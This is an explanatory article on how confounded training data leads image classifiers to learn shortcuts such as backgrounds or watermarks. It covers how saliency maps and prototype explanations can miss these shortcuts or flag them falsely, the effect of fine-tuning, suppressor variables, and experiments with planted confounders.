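# Confounded training data and misleading prototype and saliency explanations, and the effect of fine-tuning

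## Confounders, saliency maps, prototypes and fine-tuning

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their decision rule from a training set of labelled pictures. The learned rule can give right answers for a wrong reason. If most training photographs with a certain label also share a background, a watermark or a neighbouring object, the network can rely on that feature, and it will do well until it is tested on pictures where the label or the feature appears without the other. Researchers built explanation methods partly to catch this problem. The methods display the regions of a picture, or the training examples, on which a prediction is based. But when the training data are confounded in this way, the display can itself mislead, and some researchers hold that fine-tuning a pretrained network on such data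 makes the display more misleading.

Suppose a network has to sort bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Ducks mostly appear over water, and sparrows mostly do not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses this example throughout, taking it from a test dataset called Waterbirds. The label should depend on the bird's own features, such as its feet and bill, because a sparrow above a lake is still a landbird. But a network trained on such photographs often relies on the background, so it classifies its training pictures with high accuracy but misclassifies the sparrow above the lake.

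### Confounders, spurious correlations and shortcuts

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give the definition used in machine learning: an unobserved variable $C$ influences both an input feature $X$ and the target $Y$, so that $X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, which makes $X$ informative about $Y$. In the bird example, the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, not the water. Its appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so the water is one of their effects. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) reaches the same graph for image recognition in general, by elimination. A hand in the picture does not cause an object to be a ladle, so if hands and ladles appear together more often than chance would predict, and no common effect links them, something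 unobserved must cause both.

Image researchers mostly use "confounder" for the correlated feature itself, such as the water, the hand or the watermark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving the word for the common cause. That advice is sound, but the experiments most relevant here follow the looser usage, so from here on a confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. A feature that is part of the meaning, such as the shape of a bill, is called a core feature.

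The same survey distinguishes two ways that confounders in this sense get into a dataset. Some are correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and ponds. Others come from how someone collected the pictures, for instance if only the waterbird photographs have a photographer's signature in the corner. The distinction matters in practice because a network that relies on ponds will still be right about most ducks, while a network that relies on the signature loses its only cue when the pictures come from another photographer.

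The meaning of "spurious correlation" has drifted in much the same way. For a statistician it means an association that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious but stable enough to be useful for prediction. Of the 287 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. In 126 a correlation was spurious because it fails on new data, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm and in 53 because a human would not use it (a paper could count under more than one heading). These criteria can conflict. The water behind a duck is not part of the meaning of "waterbird", but it is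 a reliable cue in ordinary photographs of ducks, and birdwatchers use habitat too. Someone who wanted to classify by habitat would call the water relevant and the bill spurious. Whether evidence is wrong therefore depends on what the developer wants, which no explanation method can determine from the pixels.

A shortcut, by contrast, is a decision rule in the model that uses a confounder and fails once the correlation is gone. A dataset can contain a confounder that a given network ignores. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) further distinguishes cases where the feature alone triggers the class without the object present, such as when a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird".

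A model trained on confounded data may not rely on the confounder, so researchers need a way to measure reliance, preferably one that involves no explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that lack the confounder and that the model does not already assign to a given class, add the confounder, and record the share that switch to that class. In the bird example, this would mean placing sparrows over water and counting how many the model reclassifies as waterbirds. They class a model as reliant if the share exceeds 0.85 and as normal if it stays under 0.1 for every class and every confounder they test. Much of the research on misleading explanations depends on such a measure, because without one researchers cannot tell whether the model actually uses a shortcut that an explanation seems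 to show.

### Saliency maps and prototypes

A saliency map is an image that shows how much an attribution method credits each pixel or region for a prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the simplest kind. Near any one photograph $I$, a linear function approximates the score $S$ that a network gives to "waterbird", $S(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b$. The weights $w$ are the gradient of the score, and the size of each weight measures how strongly a small change to that pixel would move the score. Simonyan and his co-authors expected the pixels with the largest weights to lie on the object, but they may lie elsewhere when the network relies on a shortcut. The later Integrated Gradients method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the actual one and multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the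 two images at that pixel. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of that name, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of that time, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, sums the grids and discards negative values. It then stretches the result over the photograph, so its maps look like soft blobs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels.

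A prototype network stores examples and classifies a new picture by its resemblance to them. A whole-image prototype is a training photograph or the centre of a cluster of photographs, so the explanation might be that a picture shows a waterbird because it resembles these ducks. A part-prototype stands for a patch of a training image. The first part-prototype network, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019. As Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe in *This looks like what?*, it turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, compares every cell with every prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, and adds up the match scores. During training it replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image, so that the user can see what the prototype represents. Newer designs can get their prototypes in other ways. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable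 Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, cluster features from foundation models, which are large networks with broad training. A user can see when a part-prototype shows only water, but if a whole-image prototype contains both a duck and a lake, the user can't tell which of them produced the match.

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, whether or not the model should have used it. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation added to a finished black box must be unfaithful somewhere, since a perfect one would be the model itself. Prototype networks owe much of their appeal to this argument. They use the prototypes to make their predictions, so the display cannot leave out the step that decided the label. But Elhadri and colleagues point out that a match omits, among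 other things, whether colour, shape or texture produced the resemblance.

Saliency maps have no such built-in guarantee, and a tidy appearance is a poor substitute for one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Masking everything outside the highlighted region reduced the network's confidence by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. Part of that gap arises because a tighter map leaves less of the image visible, but Grad-CAM also did better in tests that deleted or restored pixels in order of importance. The network was using the whole hand, which the tidier Grad-CAM++ maps did not show.

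### Pretraining, frozen features and fine-tuning

Most developers start with an image network pretrained on a large general collection instead of training one from scratch. The collection is often ImageNet, whose 2013 competition set held 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The backbone is the part of the network that turns a picture into features, a list of numbers that later layers can use. A developer with a smaller target dataset, such as a few thousand bird photographs, must decide what to do with the pretrained backbone.

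One option is to freeze the backbone, which keeps its pretrained features unchanged, and train only the layers above it on the birds. If there is only a single linear layer above it, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, this is called a linear probe. The other option is full fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training all the layers, usually in small steps, and the features shift towards the new task. Full fine-tuning need not take long. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, fine-tuned a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, in five passes over a standard set of object photographs.

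The word "frozen" can be confusing in accounts of prototype networks, because ProtoPNet freezes different parts at different stages of training. First, the backbone and prototypes train together while the final layer stays fixed. Next, the prototypes move onto real patches. Then the final layer trains while the backbone and prototypes stay fixed. Because the backbone adapts to the target data in the first stage, ProtoPNet in its usual form counts as a fine-tuned network.

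Freezing the backbone does not by itself prevent a shortcut. A backbone with general pretraining very likely has features that respond to water as well as features that respond to bills, because general photographs contain plenty of both, and a linear probe trained on the bird collection can put its weight on the water. Freezing only keeps the features themselves from changing. Fine-tuning can make the water stand out more and the bill less if water is the easiest way to separate the labels, but it can also sharpen differences between bills that general pretraining left blurred. It also changes which photographs count as similar, on which prototypes depend. The bird labels play no part in similarity based on frozen features, but after fine-tuning, two photographs count as similar if they share whatever helped to tell the labels apart. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning on confounded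 data mainly emphasizes the water or the bills.

### How an explanation of a confounded model misleads

If a network classifies birds by the water in the background and a saliency map highlights that water, the map is faithful to the network even though the network uses the wrong evidence. Whether the map misleads anyone depends on the reader. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, observe that the confounders a ProtoPNet picks up become part-prototypes, including patches of sky, sea and foliage. In their illustration, all training pictures of the Crested Auklet, a seabird, contain a blue square, which becomes a prototype of the species. A patch of sea with the edge of a wing in it is more likely to mislead than a blue square, which nobody would mistake for part of a bird. A reader who knows that auklets are seabirds may find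 the sea patch reasonable, or may assume that the network relied on the wing. Elhadri and colleagues note this risk of confirmation bias for rectangular patches, which tend to include several things at once.

Saliency maps are also easy to read too charitably. They show where the decisive pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces a picture of a husky for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would be reassured about the network's reasoning.

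A false alarm is an explanation that points to a confounder the model does not rely on. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs without watermarks, then added a translucent watermark to the test pictures. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average pixel, somewhat more than they did for networks trained with the watermark as a clue to the class. A user who saw those maps would wrongly conclude that the networks had learned to rely on watermarks. The watermark did have a small effect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks' ability to separate the two animals fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried it, but being slightly disturbed by an unfamiliar mark is a different fault from using a shortcut. Suppressors, features that carry no information about the label but help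 a model remove noise from another feature, can also receive credit. Rudin describes the same kind of error outside vision. A recidivism model may use only age and criminal history, but because these are correlated with race, an explanation that cites race can reproduce the model's predictions and still be false about how it works.

In a miss, the model relies on a confounder and the explanation looks sound. Bacha and George fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on pictures of sheep and cows, after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, and often labelled sheep without it as cows. When they ran Grad-CAM on one of these errors, the map highlighted the sheep. It could not show the square's influence, because the network had based the label on the square's absence. Arguably, the map was as faithful as a map of that photograph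 can be. The square turned up only when they traced the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most. Watermarks and tags are prone to this kind of miss, but backgrounds are not, since a bird photograph always has some background for a map to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues measured both failures by comparing the maps of a model that relies on the confounder with those of a normal model. If the two models' maps look alike on pictures that contain the confounder, the method is prone to false alarms. If they look alike on pictures without it, a user who does not know what to look for gets no warning. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

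"Worse explanations" can therefore mean different things. If an explanation accurately shows that the model relies on a shortcut, the model is at fault, and replacing the explanation method would only remove the evidence. A false alarm leads a developer to repair a model that may have nothing wrong with it, while a miss allows a defective model to be deployed.

The map that highlights the water is a success for an auditor, whose job is to find such defects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recalls the best-known examples, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and one that recognised wolves by the snow. Researchers discovered the horse case by grouping large numbers of maps by similarity and having people inspect the groups. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026),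 newer methods locate the shortcut automatically by comparing the model's maps with those of a second network that predicts the suspected confounder. With prototype networks, the auditor can also remove the confounded prototype, as users do in Bontempelli and colleagues' method. Clark and colleagues doubt how much the horse case proves, however, because the tag was conspicuous as well as predictive of the class, and in their experiments the maps highlighted conspicuous marks whether or not they predicted the class.

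The same ambiguity applies to any comparison of explanations before and after fine-tuning. If more explanations highlight the water afterwards, the model may have deteriorated by relying more on water, and the explanations correctly reflect this. Alternatively, its reliance may be unchanged, and more of the explanations are highlighting water falsely. If fewer highlight the water, fine-tuning could have removed the shortcut, or the explanations could be missing it more often. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the model directly, by changing the background and checking whether the predicted label changes.

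## Why a correlation misleads the model and its explanation

Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on the training photographs, and relying on a confounder is often the quickest way to do that. The confounder may predict the label better than the core features do, or it may be easier to learn. Explanations can mislead even when the model takes no shortcut, because the model may still use the background in a way that looks like a shortcut on a saliency map.

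### When the background predicts better

Suppose that half the birds in a training set are waterbirds, and that a classifier has only two cues, the background and the shape of the bill. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. The bill, which is hard to make out in some of them, agrees in 85%. Among birds with the same label, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other. Let the label $y$, the background $b$ and the bill $s$ each take the value $+1$ for "waterbird" and $-1$ for "landbird". Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a waterbird as a weighted sum:

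$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid b,s)}{P(y=-1\mid b,s)} = b\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} + s\,\log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 2.94\,b + 1.73\,s$$

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns these same weights if it has enough data. Because the background's weight (2.94) is larger than the bill's (1.73), the background decides the prediction whenever the two cues conflict. They conflict in 18.5% of the photographs, and the background is right in 77% of those. The classifier therefore scores 95%, while one that used only the bill would score 85%, and no rule based on these two cues does better than 95% on data of this kind. But if someone places the birds on random backgrounds, accuracy falls to 50%, because the classifier always follows the background. The classifier that used only the bill would still score 85%.

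The bill affects the score but never changes the label. When the cues agree, the log-odds have a magnitude of 4.68, or 99% confidence. When they conflict, the magnitude is 1.21, or 77% confidence. A saliency map that divided the score in proportion to the weights would give the bill 37% of the credit on a duck over water. The map would be correct about the score, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the classifier would recognise the duck on land.

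Accuracy drops to 50% only if the classifier has a single core feature. If the feet are added as a third cue, also right 85% of the time and independent of the others, the bill and feet have a combined weight of 3.47, enough to outweigh the background whenever they agree. Accuracy is then 96.5% on the original photographs and 85% on random backgrounds. This calculation assumes the features are already available, but a neural network has to learn them during training, and some are harder to learn than others.

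### When the background is easier to learn

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Researchers have long observed that it tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which they call simplicity bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a strong version of this for one artificial problem.

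In their problem, the label depends on whether two binary features differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither feature is useful alone, as if a long bill meant "waterbird" on a small bird and "landbird" on a large one. A third, spurious feature agrees with the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining features are noise. The XOR rule is always right, so the shortcut is the worse predictor here, unlike the background in the calculation above, but the network still learns the shortcut. As the number of features $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough training data for the same kind of network to learn the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent.

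The proof also shows how the network comes to rely on the spurious feature. Early in training, the weights on the spurious feature and the XOR features both grow exponentially, but the spurious feature has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ and soon determines the predictions. The network then classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The misclassified examples still produce large errors, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the XOR rule.

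The theorem covers networks with two layers, small random starting weights and large batches of fresh examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. Because this assumption concerns a limit, the theorem cannot be used to predict what happens in a particular dataset with, say, 5% exceptions. In a simulation with 100 features and 10% exceptions, the shortcut still suppressed the XOR rule. With a larger share, some of the network's units eventually learned the rule while others kept the shortcut.

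For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer a simplified calculation for a single unit. The shortcut's contribution to the score settles at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which for 5% exceptions is the same 2.94 as the background's weight above. The XOR feature then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Cutting the exceptions from 5% to 1% reduces this rate to about a third of its value. If the same holds for photographs, adding a few more training images of sparrows over water would shorten how long a network relies on the water.

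*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) examines whether a network ever stops using its shortcut. It focuses on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step. If the shortcut needs larger weights than the rule based on core features, this shrinkage should slowly push the network from the shortcut to that rule. The paper derives a delay proportional to $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{sc}}{V_{st}}$, where $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage and $V_{sc}$ and $V_{st}$ are the squared sizes of the weights for the shortcut and the core-feature rule. With too little decay the network should keep the shortcut, and with too much it should learn nothing well.

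Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to which they added coloured borders that matched the class with varying reliability. They then measured accuracy on photographs without borders:

| Share of training borders that match the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The last figure is what guessing would achieve. At 95%, the network clearly depended on the borders but had also learned a good deal about the objects, so a network can rely on a shortcut to varying degrees.

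The results for weight decay support the account much less well. With 95% matching borders, weak decay left 58–69% accuracy on photographs without borders, moderate decay 55–58%, and strong decay 26–44%. If moderate decay had moved the network away from the shortcut, accuracy should have risen. The predicted relation between decay and delay did not appear on CIFAR-10 either. The theory is also inconsistent, because it assumes that the shortcut has the larger weights, but one of its arguments for why training reaches the shortcut first depends on the shortcut having the smaller ones. The experiment shows how much the strength of the correlation matters, but when a network abandons a shortcut remains an open question.

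### When the background only removes noise

A saliency map can highlight the background even if the background has no connection with the label. Suppose now that waterbirds have paler breasts than landbirds, and that the weather varies from one photograph to the next. The measured brightness of the breast, $x_1$, depends on both the bird and the weather. The brightness of the sky beside it, $x_2$, depends only on the weather. In the simplest version,

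$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $y$ is again $+1$ or $-1$ and $\eta$ is random noise from the weather. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label perfectly. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the breast alone gives 84% accuracy and the sky alone gives 50%, no better than guessing.

The gradient of $f$ is $+1$ for the breast and $-1$ for the sky, so a map of gradient sizes shows them as equally important. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does much the same, assigning $3$ to the breast and $-2$ to the sky for a waterbird photographed when $\eta = 2$. A reader would think that the sky helps to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but it is a suppressor and does not.

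*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes an example from brain research with two measurement channels. One records a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records the disturbance alone. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first. Neuroscientists often took large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task, and the paper warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In a second example, one channel correlates with the label at 0.83 and the other at only 0.04, but the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight.

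Haufe and his co-authors also proposed a remedy for linear models, replacing each weight with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the bird example, the output equals $y$. Its covariance with the breast is 1, and its covariance with the sky is 0 because the weather and the species are independent. The explanation therefore omits the sky, although the model still uses it.

Saliency methods mostly lack such a correction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested them on synthetic images in which the pixels related to the class were known. Most of the methods tested could not separate those pixels from suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the problem mathematically, using an informative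 feature and a suppressor whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ relative to the informative feature, which can be arbitrarily large. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor whenever $c$ is not zero. The methods that assigned it none all used statistics of the training data, such as the covariance, as well as the model.

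Tests that delete the highlighted features do not detect the problem. Removing the sky from the bird model's images lowers its accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a saliency map that highlights the sky passes the test.

The problem can also arise in non-linear models and prototype networks. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to three non-linear image problems, where popular methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) looks for a remedy in such models. The last step of a ProtoPNet is a linear model, because it adds up weighted match scores. A prototype that shows bare sky could therefore have a large weight because it corrects the other match scores for the weather, and a user who saw the prototype would have no way of knowing this.

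### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that a saliency method should credit a feature only if the feature has a statistical association with the label. Users tend to assume that credited features have this association, but most methods are designed to find features that influence the model's output. They give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A doctor who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

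Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. The output of the bird model always equals $y$, so it is statistically independent of the sky. If a cloud passes over, the breast and the sky darken together and the score stays the same. But if someone edits the photograph to darken only the sky, the score rises, and the model can classify a landbird as a waterbird. So the model does depend on the sky when the breast is held fixed, even though its output is independent of the sky across the unedited photographs.

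This complicates the direct tests of reliance that researchers use to check explanations. Pasting a bird onto a new background is an edit of the second kind, so it can change the predicted label whether the background is a confounder or a suppressor. To tell which, researchers also have to check whether the background alone predicts the label in the training data.

By contrast, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that in most applications the purpose of an explanation is to describe the model. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a method that averages a feature's effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could become known. One version breaks the correlations between features and credits only the features the model uses. The other keeps the correlations, and when applied to a model that predicted deaths from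 age, income, blood pressure and waist size, it also credited body mass index, which was not an input. For people refused a loan, breaking the correlations was more useful, because changing the highest-ranked features reduced the predicted risk of default much further. But keeping the correlations identified more of the right genes in a simulation where 40 out of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or about the world.

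However, Shapley values that keep the correlations still credit suppressors. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. Both breakfast and diabetes raise blood sugar. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, since the breakfast explains the reading by itself. These Shapley values therefore count the carbohydrates in breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might infer that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

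Requiring an association with the label has a serious weakness of its own. In the XOR problem, neither of the two core features is associated with the label when taken alone, but the spurious feature is. Even if a network had learned the XOR rule perfectly, a method that obeyed the requirement could credit only the spurious feature. Martin and Haufe concede the general point with a similar example, the product of two independent variables. Their example works if the variables take the values $1$ and $-1$, but not with the printed values of 0 and 1.

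Testing whether a feature is informative once the others are known does not help either, because both the XOR features and the suppressor pass. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that a feature's association with the label on its own and its association given the other features do not imply each other, and that no single score can show both. The two cases differ in their causal structure, so Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that relies on a causal diagram. It measures how much a feature would tell us about the label if someone set the other features by hand instead of observing them. In the breakfast example, a blood-sugar value set by hand gives no information about diabetes, so the carbohydrates receive no credit.

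It is hard to see how this method would work for photographs, since nobody has a causal diagram of the pixels. If we make the obvious assumption that each pixel is an effect of the scene and no pixel influences another, then setting the other pixels by hand gives no information about the label. The method then reduces to measuring each pixel's association with the label separately, which fails on XOR.

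Chen and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to check a model for defects. The bird model does subtract the sky, and a map that left the sky out would hide the fact that the model fails on photographs with an overexposed sky. A map that includes the sky is faithful to the model, but it is wrong to infer from it that the sky helps to identify the bird. A developer who made that inference and cropped out the sky to remove a supposed shortcut would lose 16 points of accuracy. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves accept that no single explanation can serve every user. A developer may want to know every feature that the model uses, while a doctor wants to know whether any of them is a confounder, for which a saliency map is not enough.

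### What theory cannot settle about real networks

These arguments establish what can happen, but not how often or how strongly it happens in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested the warning about brain recordings by adding artificial signals to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient. Their linear classifiers gave weight to electrodes without a signal, but mainly when the signal was weak, and these electrodes rarely ranked among the top ten. They add that it is difficult to know how strong the signal is in a real problem. It is even harder for photographs, where one would have to know which pixels vary with the weather and which with the species.

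LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem on shortcuts assumes that training starts from small random weights, but a pretrained backbone probably already has features for both bills and water. The proof depends on the spurious feature having a head start, which may be much smaller in a pretrained backbone or may belong to the bill instead. Predicting what fine-tuning does to such a backbone therefore requires a separate theory.

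Both worked examples also assume that the map accurately reflects the model's weights. This is true of a gradient in a linear model but may not be true for deep networks. Clark and colleagues point out that a watermark can also be a suppressor if it appears at random and partly covers the animal, but their maps highlighted the watermark regardless of its role in the training data.

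## Experiments on saliency maps with planted confounders

Checking whether a saliency map is right requires knowing what the model used, and nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Some researchers therefore plant a confounder. They add a mark to the training pictures of one class, train a network on them, and test whether adding the mark to other pictures changes the network's predictions. If it does, a correct map of a marked picture must highlight the mark. They can also train a second network on pictures where the mark is absent or unrelated to the class. A map from that network should not highlight the mark as evidence for the class, so researchers can use the two networks to detect both misses and false alarms.

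### The watermark on the horse photographs

In the best-known case of a saliency map exposing a confounder, the confounder was not planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.) The first classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that converts small local patterns in a picture into a long list of statistics and scores them with a linear model. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 80% and 82%.

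In the maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was concentrated on a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which researchers had not noticed despite using the collection as a benchmark for years. When Lapuschkin and his co-authors removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

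People understandably took this as a success for saliency maps. Accuracy could not have revealed the shortcut, because the test pictures carried the tag too. The researchers used the map to find a likely shortcut, then confirmed it by editing the pictures. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in January 2026, still recreates the analysis to demonstrate its tools.

The edits prove that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but as Clark and colleagues caution, the map may have highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous. The neural network provides some evidence against that explanation. Removing the tag changed neither its prediction nor its map, so the method seems to have distinguished a model that used the tag from one that did not. But Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different variants of layer-wise relevance propagation for the two classifiers, which may partly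 explain the difference between the maps.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) relies on the map alone. It reports training another deep network, VGG16, on the same collection and finding high relevance on the watermark in a horse picture, which it takes as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut. That may be true, since different networks can learn different rules from the same pictures. But the experiments with planted confounders cast doubt on whether a highlighted mark justifies that conclusion.

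In the 2019 study, the fine-tuned network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. The saliency maps showed this, but people who looked through the maps for all 20 classes overlooked it. The researchers noticed it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues planted three kinds of signal: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. The network's tasks were to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and identify ten dog breeds in photographs. Each signal went with a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

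They then sorted the networks by the test of reliance described in the first section, which they call the spurious score. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 85% and as normal if it scored below 10%. The results are averages over five networks of each kind.

Their measures all compare two images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), written $S$, which is 1 for identical images. $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ are the maps of a spurious and a normal network, and $x_{\text{spu}}$ and $x_{\text{norm}}$ are the same picture with and without the signal. $g$ is an ideal map that highlights only the signal.

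| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | $S(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, g)$ | The spurious network's map correctly shows the signal |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | $S(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\, E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{norm}}))$ | On clean pictures, the spurious network's map looks normal, so it gives no warning |
| False alarm (FAM) | $S(E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}}))$ | On marked pictures, the normal network's map looks like the spurious network's |
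| False alarm against the ideal map (FAM-GT) | $S(E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, g)$ | The normal network's map shows a signal that the network does not use |

As a rule of thumb, they read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

They tested four saliency methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The table below gives the results for the tag, with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs in that order in each cell.

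| Method (tag) | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

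For the dog photographs, the saliency methods scored similarly on networks that relied on the tag (K-SSD) and networks that ignored it (FAM-GT). The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, SmoothGrad 0.76 and 0.73, and Integrated Gradients 0.79 and 0.77. A developer who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients had a K-SSD score of 0.67 and a FAM-GT score of 0.46.

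Guided Backpropagation had the best K-SSD scores, but it also scored highest on nearly every measure of failure. One explanation from earlier research is that methods of this type barely respond to the weights in a network's upper layers, so their maps look much the same whatever the network has learned.

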